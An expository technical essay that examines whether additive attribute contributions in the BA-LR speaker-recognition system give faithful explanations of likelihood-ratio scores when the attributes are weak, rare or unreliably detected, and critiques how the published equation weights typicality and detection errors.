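# Whether attribute-based explanations of a classifier's score are faithful when the attributes are weak evidence

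## What an attribute contribution claims

Speaker recognition is the task of deciding from sound alone whether two recordings contain the same speaker. Smart assistants and biometric locks rely on it, and forensic laboratories use it to compare, for example, an intercepted call with a suspect's voice. Each comparison is called a *trial*. The system gives each trial a numerical *score*, which is compared with a threshold to reach a decision. *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019), written for a public competition, calls for the score to be a log-likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the speech if the speaker is the same, divided by its probability if the speaker is someone else, and the score is the natural logarithm of the LR. A positive score favours the same speaker, and a negative score favours different speakers.

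A court given only a single number can do little but accept or reject it. Ben-Amor (2024), in *Deep modeling based on voice attributes for explainable speaker recognition*, therefore built the likelihood ratio from *attributes*, properties that a recording either has or lacks and that the system uses as units of evidence. The thesis slides sketch what a court might one day see: a likelihood ratio of 50, the product of factors of 10 for nasality, 5 for breathiness and 1 for a female voice. The explanation offered to the court is that nasality is rare, reliable and has the biggest weight. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, 2.30 + 1.61 + 0 = 3.91. Each term is the *contribution* of one attribute, the part of the score that the explanation assigns to it. A score that is exactly the sum of one term per attribute is an *additive score*.

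The working system has 205 unnamed attributes, which a neural network found in its training speech. Ben-Amor reports that an attribute present in both recordings adds a large positive term, one present in only one recording adds a negative term, and one absent from both adds almost nothing. *BA-LR*, the guide to the system's public code, describes some important attributes that raise or lower the score. Many other attributes have contributions near zero, and these are the hard ones to interpret.

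### Why evidence can be added

Adding up evidence needs a justification, since most quantities that bear on a question do not simply add. The justification here is the *weight of evidence*, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used it to explain the outputs of classifiers. It starts from odds, the probability of a hypothesis *h* divided by the probability that *h* is false. Bayes' rule, written in logarithms of odds, gives

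$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\bar h\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

The left side is the log-odds after seeing the evidence *e*, the first term on the right is the log-odds before it, and the last term is the weight of evidence. When *h* is "same speaker", this weight is the log-likelihood ratio. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. The fever's weight is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the flu is common or rare. In court, likewise, a likelihood ratio of 50 turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into odds of 1 to 20, which still favour a different speaker.

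When the evidence comes in parts, the chain rule of probability splits its weight:

$$\log\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid h)}{P(e_1,e_2\mid \bar h)}=\log\frac{P(e_1\mid h)}{P(e_1\mid \bar h)}+\log\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,h)}{P(e_2\mid e_1,\bar h)}$$

This is exact and needs no assumption, but the last term is the weight of the second attribute once the first is known. An attribute system normally computes the weight of each attribute on its own, which is simpler. The two weights agree if the attributes are independent among same-speaker trials and also among different-speaker trials. Suppose instead that two attributes always occur together and that each alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. Adding their separate weights gives 3.22, a ratio of 25, although the second attribute adds no information and the true ratio is still 5. The exact formula gives 1.61 to whichever attribute comes first and 0 to the other,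 so the total is right but the shares depend on the order.

Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024), in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, assume that their attributes are independent. They are partly reassured by the fairly low correlations between the attributes, but warn that any remaining correlation can inflate the final ratio.

### Three claims in one entry

A reader who finds "nasality, +2.30" in the list will probably draw three conclusions. The first is about the model, that nasality supplied 2.30 of the 3.91 points. The second is about the world, that shared nasality really is ten times as probable when the speaker is the same. The third is about the name, that the property labelled "nasality" is nasality. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

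*Faithfulness* concerns the claim about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The paper adds that a list of numbers does not determine what is being claimed about that behaviour. A reader may take the list as a forecast of how the score would move if the attributes changed, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the few attributes that matter.

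These readings differ even when the score is additive. Deleting the nasality term from the sketch lowers the score by exactly 2.30, which matches the entry. If nasality were present in only one recording, though, its term would turn negative and the score would fall by more than 2.30, so the entry underestimates the effect of a mismatch.

A faithful entry can still be poor evidence. Ben-Amor and van der Vloed's team tested the 205-attribute system on Dutch recordings made under forensic conditions, with parameters estimated on a mostly English collection. They assessed the likelihood ratios with a measure on which lower is better and a system that always answered "LR = 1", giving no opinion, would score 1. On intercepted telephone calls, the values in the best of fifteen data splits were between 8.8 and 10.2, far worse than giving no opinion. Shifting and rescaling the totals reduced them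 to between 0.38 and 0.45. Every contribution was an exact part of its sum throughout, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

An explanation can also mislead because an attribute has the wrong name. If an attribute labelled "nasality" responds to the telephone line instead, its term still correctly states its contribution to the score, but the explanation wrongly credits that contribution to nasality. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a similar problem in networks assembled from named building blocks. Other researchers had called the resulting explanations unfaithful because some blocks did not behave as their names suggested, even though the chain of blocks described the computation precisely.

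Jacovi and Goldberg also ran an experiment on text classifiers that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. They removed the words, kept only the pattern of which positions the model had selected, and trained a second classifier to predict the model's decision from that pattern. For one such model, on film reviews, the predictions were right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the original model used the pattern, but it shows that an explanation can state exactly which words went into a decision and still leave open whether the model used their meaning, as readers naturally assume, or something else about the selection.

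### Faithful is not the same as convincing

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality *plausibility* and argue that it should be kept separate from faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

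Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, and that models advertised as "inherently interpretable", which include additive scores, must pass the same tests as any others.

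Plausibility is an even poorer guide for small contributions. Most people would be surprised to learn that a rare nasal quality counted against two recordings having the same speaker, but hardly anyone has an expectation about whether a common voice trait should add 0.04 or subtract it, so either value seems plausible. Readers can also misread the format. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten machine-learning practitioners to use weight-of-evidence explanations, some confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The corresponding mistake in a voice comparison would be to think a negative contribution means the attribute is absent, when it indicates a mismatch.

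### What "contributes little" can mean

*Typicality*, written T, is how common an attribute is in the reference population. It matters because people can easily share a common attribute by chance. *Triplet loss based embeddings for forensic speaker identification in Spanish* (2021) states that the numerator of the likelihood ratio can be considered a measure of similarity and the denominator a measure of typicality. *Discriminative power* is how much knowing an attribute helps, on average, to tell the classes apart. Ben-Amor and colleagues conflate the two when they describe typicality as the attribute's "discriminative power".

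An attribute's typicality, meaning how common it is among speakers, differs from its discriminative power, as the following examples show. They assume perfect detection and unrelated speakers. If 1% of speakers have an attribute, finding it in both recordings gives a likelihood ratio of 100, but two different speakers will differ on it in only about 2% of trials. An attribute that 99% of speakers have separates different speakers just as rarely, and sharing it gives a ratio of about 1.01. If half of all speakers have the attribute, sharing it gives a ratio of 2, but different speakers differ on it half the time. Low typicality therefore makes a match strong evidence without making the attribute useful in most trials. Detection also matters, because an attribute that the system detects at random still has a typicality but has no discriminative power.

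The phrase "this attribute contributes little" can mean that the attribute alone is weakly associated with the class, or that it has little effect on the score of the model in use. *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification* (2024) reports figures of both kinds for a system that compares speakers by gender, profession, nationality and age. For single attributes, it gives the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Guessing would score 0.5. With correct labels, the rate was 0.25 for profession alone, 0.27 for nationality and 0.36 for gender. The attributes' importance scores in the full models followed the same trend.

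That agreement was found in one system with four attributes, and it can easily fail in others. If two attributes carry nearly the same information, a model may put all its weight on one of them, and the other then has no effect on the score, however well it would predict the class alone. Ben-Amor and colleagues refitted their sum with a method that can set weights to exactly zero, and the refitted versions kept between 101 and 159 of the 205 attributes, depending on the recording device and session. The discarded attributes contribute nothing to the new score, although their association with speakers hasn't changed. Conversely, a model fitted to too little data can give a large weight to an attribute that has almost no real association with the class.

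A small contribution in a single trial is poor evidence that an attribute is weak. *PhiNet* (2026) describes a speaker-verification network that compares two recordings phoneme by phoneme (phonemes are units of speech sound, such as vowels) and takes a weighted average of the similarities, giving low weights to phonemes that separate speakers poorly. A phoneme's term in that average may be small because its weight is low, or because its weight is high but the recordings differ on that phoneme. Only a low weight makes the phoneme a *weak attribute*, one whose contribution is usually small compared with the whole score.

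### Why the small entries matter

Weak attributes cannot simply be rounded to zero, because many small contributions can together change the decision. Take a trial with invented figures in which one strong attribute adds 2.30 to the score and another subtracts 2.20. The result is +0.10, which is just above a threshold of zero and so favors the same speaker. Forty weak attributes at −0.05 each then bring the total to −1.90, and the decision flips. None of the forty decides the case alone, but an explanation that listed only the two strong attributes would point to the wrong answer.

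Common advice about which attributes to display makes this easy to miss. For long lists, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the most salient entries and cite Good's rule of thumb, a threshold of 2 in absolute value, which in natural-log units is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. This rule would hide all forty attributes above. In Ben-Amor's sketch, it would hide the factor of 5 and leave nasality as the only visible reason.

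In other settings, the format of an explanation gives small contributions prominence. A creditor in the United States who refuses a loan must send the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, then names a fixed number of the largest contributions. If two factors account for nearly all the difference and the notice has room for four, the other two places go to factors that contributed little, and a very small gap may decide which factor gets the last place. The applicant sees four reasons without numbers,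 and may spend a year working on the fourth without knowing how little it contributed.

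## How typicality and detection errors set the strength of an attribute

A contribution of 0.04 may be what the evidence warrants. The right size depends on how common the attribute is among speakers and how often the system makes mistakes detecting it. Forensic geneticists face the same problem when they read DNA from very small samples. In *Interpreting low template DNA profiles*, Balding and Buckleton (2009) use *drop-out* for when an allele (a variant of the DNA at one location) that a person carries is missing from the profile, and *drop-in* for when a spurious allele appears from stray DNA. For voices, drop-out means missing an attribute that the speaker has, and drop-in means detecting one that the speaker lacks.

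Balding and Buckleton treat the suspect's profile as free of error because a laboratory can usually take a good sample from a suspect. Ben-Amor and colleagues point out that a voice has no such ground truth, and that either recording may contain errors. They assume that errors in one recording are independent of errors in the other. The model below makes the same assumption, but its formula differs from the one in their working system.

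### A model with two states

Suppose that a share *T* of speakers has an attribute and the rest lack it. The system detects the attribute with probability *p*₁ in a recording of someone who has it, so *p*₁ is one minus the drop-out probability. It detects the attribute with probability *p*₀, the drop-in probability, in a recording of someone who lacks it. For a recording of a randomly chosen speaker, the probability of detection is

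$$q = T p_1 + (1-T)\,p_0$$

The term *Tp*₁ covers correct detections and the other term covers false ones. If two recordings come from unrelated speakers, detections in one are independent of detections in the other. The system therefore detects the attribute in both with probability *q*², in neither with probability (1−*q*)², in only the first with probability *q*(1−*q*), and in only the second with the same probability, *q*(1−*q*).

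Two recordings of one speaker have the same true state behind them. If the speaker has the attribute, the system detects it twice with probability *p*₁², and if not, with probability *p*₀². Weighting these by the shares of speakers gives *Tp*₁² + (1−*T*)*p*₀². Balding and Buckleton build their DNA ratios in the same way, by summing over the true states that could lie behind an observation. The result is an average of squares, which exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

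$$T p_1^2 + (1-T)\,p_0^2 = q^2 + c, \qquad c = T(1-T)(p_1-p_0)^2$$

So *c* measures how much speakers differ in their chance of triggering a detection. It is zero if everyone has the attribute, if nobody does, or if the system detects it equally often in people who have it and people who lack it. Shared absence also becomes more probable by *c* when the speaker is the same. The probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, so each of the two kinds of mismatch becomes less probable by *c*. Dividing the same-speaker probabilities by the different-speaker probabilities gives the three likelihood ratios:

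$$LR_{\text{both}} = 1+\frac{c}{q^2}, \qquad LR_{\text{neither}} = 1+\frac{c}{(1-q)^2}, \qquad LR_{\text{mismatch}} = 1-\frac{c}{q(1-q)}$$

If *p*₁ and *p*₀ differ and the population contains both kinds of speaker, agreement on the attribute is evidence for the same speaker, and disagreement is evidence for different speakers. The strength of this evidence varies greatly, as three invented attributes show.

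| Attribute | *T* | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | LR, both present | LR, both absent | LR, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare, well detected | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 12.4 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| B: held by half, fairly well detected | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| C: held by half, poorly detected | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

For B, *q* is 0.415 and *c* is 0.081, so shared presence gives 1 + 0.081/0.172, or 1.47. No observation the system can make about C moves the odds by more than about 5%.

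### Why the population belongs in the ratio

Two recordings that both show A are as similar in that respect as two that both show C, but the first match gives a ratio of 12.4 and the second 1.05. Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, argues against methods that measure similarity but not typicality. Morrison (2024), in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, cites Vergeer's counterargument that such methods are acceptable if they perform better than the prior odds alone. The dispute hardly arises for a binary attribute, because every ratio has *q* in its denominator and so takes the population into account.

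*La voix, une modalité d'identification unique avec ses limites et ses risques* (Bonastre, 2024) defines typicality, *T*, on one slide as the frequency of pairs who share the attribute, and on the next as the frequency of the attribute in the reference population. These values differ for B, which half of all speakers have but only a quarter of pairs share. Using 0.25 as the share of speakers in the formulas would wrongly raise the ratio for shared presence from 1.47 to 1.82.

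### Missing an attribute and inventing one

Drop-out affects the strength of a match only when drop-in is possible. If drop-in never happens, *p*₁ cancels from the ratio for shared presence, leaving exactly 1/*T*. For A that would be 20, however often the system missed the attribute, because two detections would prove that both speakers had it. A drop-in probability of 1% reduces the ratio to 12.4.

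Raising the drop-in probability for A from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the ratio to 3.9. False detections then outnumber correct ones, because there are nineteen speakers without the attribute for each speaker who has it. Raising the drop-out probability by the same amount instead leaves the ratio at 12.1. For B, the same increase in drop-in reduces the ratio only from 1.47 to 1.37. A rare attribute is strong evidence only when the rate of false detections is very low, and an explanation that calls it strong "because it is rare" omits this condition.

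Drop-out matters most when the system detects an attribute in only one of the recordings. With perfect detection, this mismatch would rule out a common speaker, and the ratio would be 0. The more often the system misses attributes, the more plausible it is that an error caused the mismatch, and the closer the ratio moves to 1.

Balding and Buckleton discuss a London murder trial in which the prosecution said that one of the defendants, Richard Bates, was the source of DNA mixed with the victim's. Neither of his two alleles at a locus called D18 appeared in the crime-scene profile. The likelihood ratio at D18 was 0.056, strong evidence in his favour, if the drop-out probability was 0.05, but a nearly neutral 0.76 if that probability was 0.5. The prosecution in effect left the locus out, which amounts to setting its ratio to 1. The omission did not determine whether the overall evidence pointed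 to Bates, because the total ratio over all ten loci was in the millions on either assumption. Still, Balding and Buckleton warn that leaving out such a locus, which many regard as neutral or cautious, can be very unfair to defendants when the victim's DNA may be hiding the culprit's alleles.

Heavy drop-out is also normal among voice attributes. One real attribute in Bonastre's slides, number 207, has a typicality of 0.565 and a drop-out of 0.783, so the system misses it in nearly four out of five recordings of speakers who have shown it at least once. With these values, the two-state model gives a ratio for shared presence of 1.77 with no drop-in, 1.33 with 5% drop-in, and 1.03 with 15%. At 15%, the system detects the attribute almost as often in people who lack it as in people who have it, so a middling attribute of the B kind becomes one of the C kind.

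### Strength averaged over trials

A table of likelihood ratios does not show which attribute is most useful, because some outcomes are much rarer than others. A measure of discriminative power must weight each outcome by its frequency. A natural choice is the expected log-LR over same-speaker trials, which is each outcome's log-LR multiplied by its probability in those trials, summed over all outcomes.

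This measure is older than automatic speaker recognition. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), recalls that Alan Turing used an expected weight of evidence to judge the value of Banburismus, a codebreaking procedure of the Second World War. Good prefers averaging the logarithm of the ratio to averaging the ratio itself because logarithms add up across pieces of evidence. The average logarithm is never negative when the hypothesis is true, and according to Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, it is zero only if the evidence is irrelevant.

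| Attribute | Both present, same speaker | Both absent, same speaker | Mismatch, same speaker | Average log-LR, same speaker | Average log-LR, different speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 0.0546 | −0.0372 |
| B | 25.3% | 42.3% | 32.3% | 0.0565 | −0.0583 |
| C | 21.3% | 31.3% | 47.5% | 0.0008 | −0.0008 |

A and B are almost equally useful in same-speaker trials, although A is ten times rarer and a match on it is much stronger evidence. The system finds A in both recordings in only one same-speaker trial in forty. In most of the others it finds A in neither, which adds just 0.02 to the score. B never adds more than 0.39, but it changes the score appreciably in every trial. In different-speaker trials, B is clearly more useful, because the speakers differ on B in 49% of trials and on A in fewer than 9%.

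B and C have the same typicality, but B has about seventy times as much discriminative power on average, so typicality alone does not determine an attribute's strength. An attribute held by half the population is useful if the system detects it well. C is weaker because its gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is only 0.20, compared with 0.57 for B.

The gap has such a severe effect because it is effectively squared twice. Let ρ be *c*/(*q*(1−*q*)), the correlation between the two detections when the speaker is the same. The mismatch ratio is then 1−ρ, and when all three ratios are close to 1, the average log-LR is close to ρ²/2. For C, ρ is 0.040 and half its square is 0.0008, as in the table. Since *c* is proportional to the square of the gap and the average is roughly proportional to the square of *c*, halving the gap divides the average by about sixteen. Weak attributes are thus weaker than their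 detection rates suggest. C is detected in 55% of the recordings that should show it and 35% of those that shouldn't, but it would take about 4,800 independent attributes like C to reach the courtroom sketch's 3.91 on average, compared with about 70 like B.

### What a single weak contribution is worth

C's contribution averages 0.0008, but it also varies widely between trials. In a same-speaker trial it is +0.048, +0.033 or −0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.040, about fifty times the average. Its sign is wrong in 47.5% of same-speaker trials, because the two recordings disagree on C, and in 50.5% of different-speaker trials, because they agree. A positive entry for C is therefore only slightly better than chance as a reason to believe that the speaker is the same, even though it measures the evidence correctly.

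Good reports that the *deciban*, Turing's unit, is about the smallest weight of evidence perceptible to human judgement. It corresponds to a ratio of about 5/4, or 0.23 in natural-log units. All three of C's possible contributions are less than a quarter of a deciban. Shared absence of B contributes 0.21, just under one deciban.

None of this is a reason to remove C from the score. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) proves that updating the probabilities correctly with new information never raises the expected loss of the best decision. C is therefore harmless on average if its ratios are right. But they are so close to 1 that errors in estimating *p*₁ and *p*₀ can easily move them to the wrong side of 1, which would make C misleading.

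Adding more weak attributes strengthens the combined evidence only slowly. Good notes that the total from many small independent pieces of evidence follows an approximately normal distribution. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) shows that when log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed, their variance must be twice their mean, and the mean alone determines the equal error rate. That rate would be between 4% and 5% with a hundred independent attributes like B, but about 42% with a hundred like C, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

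The same arithmetic limits how far weak attributes should move a score. Forty independent attributes like C would add 0.03 to a same-speaker score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Chance would be a very poor explanation if forty of them together lowered the score by 1.5 points, and the forty small negative terms in the earlier example lowered it by more than that. A more natural explanation would be that the errors were connected, for instance because noise in one recording caused the system to miss many attributes at once.

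### A check that true ratios must pass

Likelihood ratios have a property that makes it possible to test them without knowing how a system computed them. Over different-speaker trials, their average must be exactly 1. Good credits the result to Turing and phrases it as a rule that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. The proof takes one line. If *i* runs over the possible outcomes,

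$$\sum_i P(i\mid \text{different})\,\frac{P(i\mid \text{same})}{P(i\mid \text{different})}=\sum_i P(i\mid \text{same})=1$$

In Good's example, a die may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. For B, the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.172, 0.342 and 0.486 when the speakers are different. Multiplying each probability by its ratio and adding the products gives 0.253 + 0.423 + 0.323 = 0.999, which differs from 1 only because of rounding.

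When a hypothesis is wrong, the likelihood ratio in its favor should still average 1. Gittelson, Buckleton and colleagues, in *Validating Software for Probabilistic Genotyping*, illustrate this with a DNA profile that one person in a billion has. Of a billion people chosen at random, 999,999,999 would get a ratio of 0 and one would get a ratio of a billion, so the average is 1. They propose using this average to test forensic software on simulated people who did not contribute to the sample. A test with only a million people, however, would probably miss the single match and give an average of 0 even if the ratios were correct.

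A related rule limits how often strong evidence can point to the wrong person: at most a share 1/*x* of different-speaker trials can have a ratio of *x* or more. *Are low LRs reliable?* (2020) uses this rule to argue that a low ratio isn't unreliable merely because it is low. Reliability depends on whether support for the wrong people turns up more often than the ratio allows. By that standard, C's 1.05 is as reliable as A's 12.4.

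As van Leeuwen and Brümmer explain, ratios computed from a model satisfy the condition automatically as long as the averages come from the same model. The check therefore tests a real system only when the trials are real recordings that were not used to fit the model. It can then reveal faults that inspecting single entries would not. For example, if a system accidentally counted A twice, as two attributes that always agree, the average of the product would be 1.28 instead of 1.

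The average ratio over different-speaker trials can be close to 1 even when some ratios are seriously wrong. Suppose an analyst treated B as perfectly detected, giving a ratio of 2 to every agreement and 0 to every mismatch. The average over different-speaker trials would be 1.03, close to the required 1, but the analyst would wrongly rule out the true speaker in 32% of same-speaker trials. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive a second condition that detects this error: the average of 1/LR over same-speaker trials must also be 1. A single ratio of 0 in those trials makes that average infinite.

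When an attribute is weak, even large errors barely change the average ratio over different-speaker trials. If a system inverted all three of C's ratios, so that agreement counted against a shared speaker and mismatch counted for one, that average would be 1.0016 rather than 1. It would take about 2,400 independent trials to put the average two standard errors above 1. Counting C twice would raise the average by the same amount.

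## Speaker recognition with binary voice attributes

Ben-Amor and Bonastre presented *BA-LR* (Binary-Attribute-based Likelihood Ratio) at a forensics workshop in Salzburg in April 2022, and later papers revised its formula. Like the two-state model, BA-LR describes each attribute by a typicality, a drop-out and a drop-in, but it combines the three differently, and the average-of-1 check shows that the difference matters.

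### From a recording to 205 bits

The attributes come from a neural network trained to tell apart the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2, a mostly English collection of about a million recordings. As Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues explain in *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes* (2023), the only training labels were the speakers' identities, with none for nasality, pitch or age. A standard network of this kind summarises each recording as an *x-vector*, a list of 256 numbers. Ben-Amor and Bonastre changed the last layer so that many of these numbers are at or near zero. During training, a classifier had to identify the speaker from this sparse list.

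After training, the system discards the classifier. It turns every value below 0.0001 into 0 and every other value into 1, so a barely active position counts as much as a strongly active one. Of the 256 positions, 51 were never active, and dropping them leaves 205. Each recording becomes a string of 205 bits, whereas an x-vector takes up 8,192 bits.

This training does little to make a position behave like an attribute in the ordinary sense. Ben-Amor lists as limitations that the network never learned to produce binary values, because the rounding comes afterwards, and that nothing in its training directly encouraged groups of speakers to share attributes. The positions also have numbers instead of names. In *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025) still call the interpretation of these positions unclear.

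### Estimating typicality, drop-out and drop-in

Ben-Amor gives each speaker in VoxCeleb2 a profile of the attributes that the network detected in at least one of the speaker's recordings. An attribute's typicality, *T*, is the share of speaker pairs in which both profiles contain it. The thesis slides illustrate this with six pairs, which means four speakers. An attribute found in three of the four profiles has *T* = 3/6, while one found in a single profile has *T* = 0. The values in Bonastre's illustration, 1/10, 3/10 and 6/10, also fit this definition if there are five speakers and two, three or four of them have the attribute. The published papers instead describe *T* as how often an attribute occurs among speakers.

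To compute drop-out for an attribute, Ben-Amor takes each speaker whose profile contains it, finds the share of that speaker's recordings without it, and averages these shares over speakers. A recording may lack the attribute because the network missed it or because the voice didn't show it that day, and drop-out counts both cases together.

Drop-in is *T* multiplied by a factor, *D*in, that is the same for every attribute; it is not a measured rate. Ben-Amor and colleagues tried many values of the factor on pairs from VoxCeleb2 and kept about 0.26, which gave the best accuracy and calibration. An earlier version of the code guide, *BA-LR*, gives 0.50 as the best value. A number chosen this way can compensate for faults elsewhere in the formula, so it can't safely be read as the frequency of false detections.

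The "at least once" rule can add falsely detected attributes to speakers' profiles. VoxCeleb2 contains about 170 recordings per speaker, so if the network falsely detected an attribute in 1% of recordings, 82% of the speakers who lack it would have it in their profiles. Each of these speakers would raise the attribute's typicality, and nearly all of their recordings would count as drop-outs. This may partly explain why attribute 207 has a drop-out of 0.783. Ben-Amor concedes that the notion of a speaker profile is misleading and that the parameter estimation is limited.

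### The equation, case by case

For each attribute, the 2024 equation covers four cases: both recordings have it (11), neither does (00), or only one does (10 and 01, which share a formula). For each case, Ben-Amor and colleagues list the true states that could have produced the observation, first under the prosecution's argument and then under the defence's. A bar marks the absence of an error, so $\bar D_{in}=1-D_{in}$ and $\bar D_{out}=1-D_{out}$.

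When neither recording shows the attribute, the prosecution has two accounts. Either the speaker lacks it, or the speaker has it and the system missed it twice. The defence has three. One of the two speakers has it and the system missed it, with no false detection in the other recording, which counts twice because it could be either speaker. Or both have it and the system missed it both times, or neither has it and there was no false detection:

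$$LR_{00}=\frac{1+D_{out}^2}{T\,\left(2D_{out}\bar D_{in}+D_{out}^2+\bar D_{in}^2\right)}$$

When both recordings show the attribute, the prosecution argues for a true match, which it treats as certain, or for two false detections. The defence argues for one false detection alongside one correct one, again counted twice, or for two false detections, or for two speakers who both have the attribute:

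$$LR_{11}=\frac{1+(D_{in}T)^2}{T\,\left(2D_{in}T\,\bar D_{out}+(D_{in}T)^2+\bar D_{out}^2\right)}$$

When only one recording shows it, the prosecution must blame an error, either a single false detection or a single miss. The defence can say that the speakers really differ, or appeal to a false detection, a miss, or one of each:

$$LR_{10}=LR_{01}=\frac{\bar D_{in}D_{in}T+\bar D_{out}D_{out}}{T\,\left(1+\bar D_{in}D_{in}T+\bar D_{out}D_{out}+D_{in}T\,D_{out}\right)}$$

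The system multiplies the 205 ratios to get the final one.

### Why the ratios fail the check

The lists of true states are sensible, but the equation does not weight each state by how common it is. Let *t* be the share of speakers who have the attribute and *d* the drop-in probability. The probability that recordings of two different speakers both lack the attribute should be

$$t^2D_{out}^2+2t(1-t)\,D_{out}(1-d)+(1-t)^2(1-d)^2$$

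The published denominator for this case has the same three products but weights them all by *T*. If *T* is the share of pairs in which both speakers have the attribute, it equals *t*², which is the right weight for the first product only. When the attribute is rare, neither speaker has it in the great majority of pairs, and the product for those pairs gets far too little weight.

The equation therefore makes shared absence of a rare attribute look like strong evidence. Whatever the error rates, the ratio for shared absence is at least 1/(2*T*), because $(D_{out}+\bar D_{in})^2$ is at most $2(1+D_{out}^2)$. Attribute A in the earlier table, which one speaker in twenty has, would have a *T* of 0.0025. Its absence from both recordings would therefore get a ratio of at least 200, but the correct ratio is 1.02.

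Shared presence has a similar problem. With perfect detection, the equation gives 1/*T*, which equals 1/*t*², but the correct ratio is 1/*t*. An attribute that half of all speakers have would get a ratio of 4 instead of 2.

Bonastre's slides give the typicality and drop-out of three real attributes. The contributions below are illustrative calculations from the 2024 equation, with *D*in = 0.26.

| Attribute | *T* | Drop-out | Both present | Both absent | Mismatch |
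|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.156 | 0.458 | +2.94 | +1.69 | +0.32 |
| 207 | 0.565 | 0.783 | +2.61 | +0.21 | −1.04 |
| 255 | 0.582 | 0.775 | +2.52 | +0.18 | −1.05 |

Attribute 9 raises the score whatever the recordings contain, because its three ratios (18.9, 5.4 and 1.4) all exceed 1. Their average over different-speaker trials must therefore also exceed 1, however often each case occurs. Attribute 207 has an average closer to 1, at about 1.3.

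The ratio for shared presence also has an upper limit. One speaker's two recordings cannot both show an attribute more often than a single recording does, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of recordings that show it. For attribute 207, the typicality and drop-out imply a share of about 16% and a limit of 6.1, or 8.2 if *T* were the share of speakers. The equation gives 13.7, which is above both limits.

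The excess comes from treating a match as certain when the speaker is the same, although the attribute had to escape drop-out twice. Only the denominator accounts for this. As a result, the more often the system misses an attribute, the more a match on it adds to the score. If attribute 207 had the same typicality but no drop-out, a match would add 0.32 instead of 2.61. This is the reverse of the interpretation given to users in the code guide, in which a discriminating and trustworthy attribute makes the most important contribution.

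The apparent reward for rarity comes partly from a constant that doesn't depend on what the recordings contain. Because *T* divides all the ratios, each attribute adds −ln *T* to every trial. For attribute 9 this constant is 1.86. Without their constants, a match on attribute 9 would add 1.08 and a match on attribute 207 would add 2.04. If a court were told that attribute 9 counts for more "because it is rare", the explanation would refer to a quantity that would be in the score even if the two recordings disagreed.

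These calculations don't fully match Ben-Amor's description of the running system, in which shared absence adds almost nothing and every mismatch lowers the score. That description fits attributes 207 and 255 but not attribute 9. Bonastre also reports lower contributions for a match on attributes 9, 207 and 255 than those calculated here (2.44, 1.93 and 1.86), though in the same order. Both presentations may use a different version of the formula or a different drop-in factor. In the equation as published, the terms are exact parts of the score but not calibrated evidence.

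### How well the system recognises speakers

A constant added to every score leaves their order unchanged, so it has no effect on the equal error rate (EER). A system can therefore separate speakers well while overstating or understating the evidence in every trial. The second fault shows up in the log-likelihood-ratio cost, the measure on which a system with no opinion scores 1:

$$C_{llr}=\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{same}}\log_2\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{LR}\right)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{different}}\log_2(1+LR)\right]$$

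*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* explains that this measure penalizes misleading ratios more the further they are from 1, and that a perfect system scores 0. Researchers usually report the actual value next to a minimum, the value the same scores would get after ideal recalibration.

In 2023, Ben-Amor and colleagues compared the attribute system with ordinary x-vectors on three collections, none of which shared speakers with the training data. One of these, Speakers in the Wild (SITW), contains uncontrolled recordings. Both systems performed worst on VOiCES.

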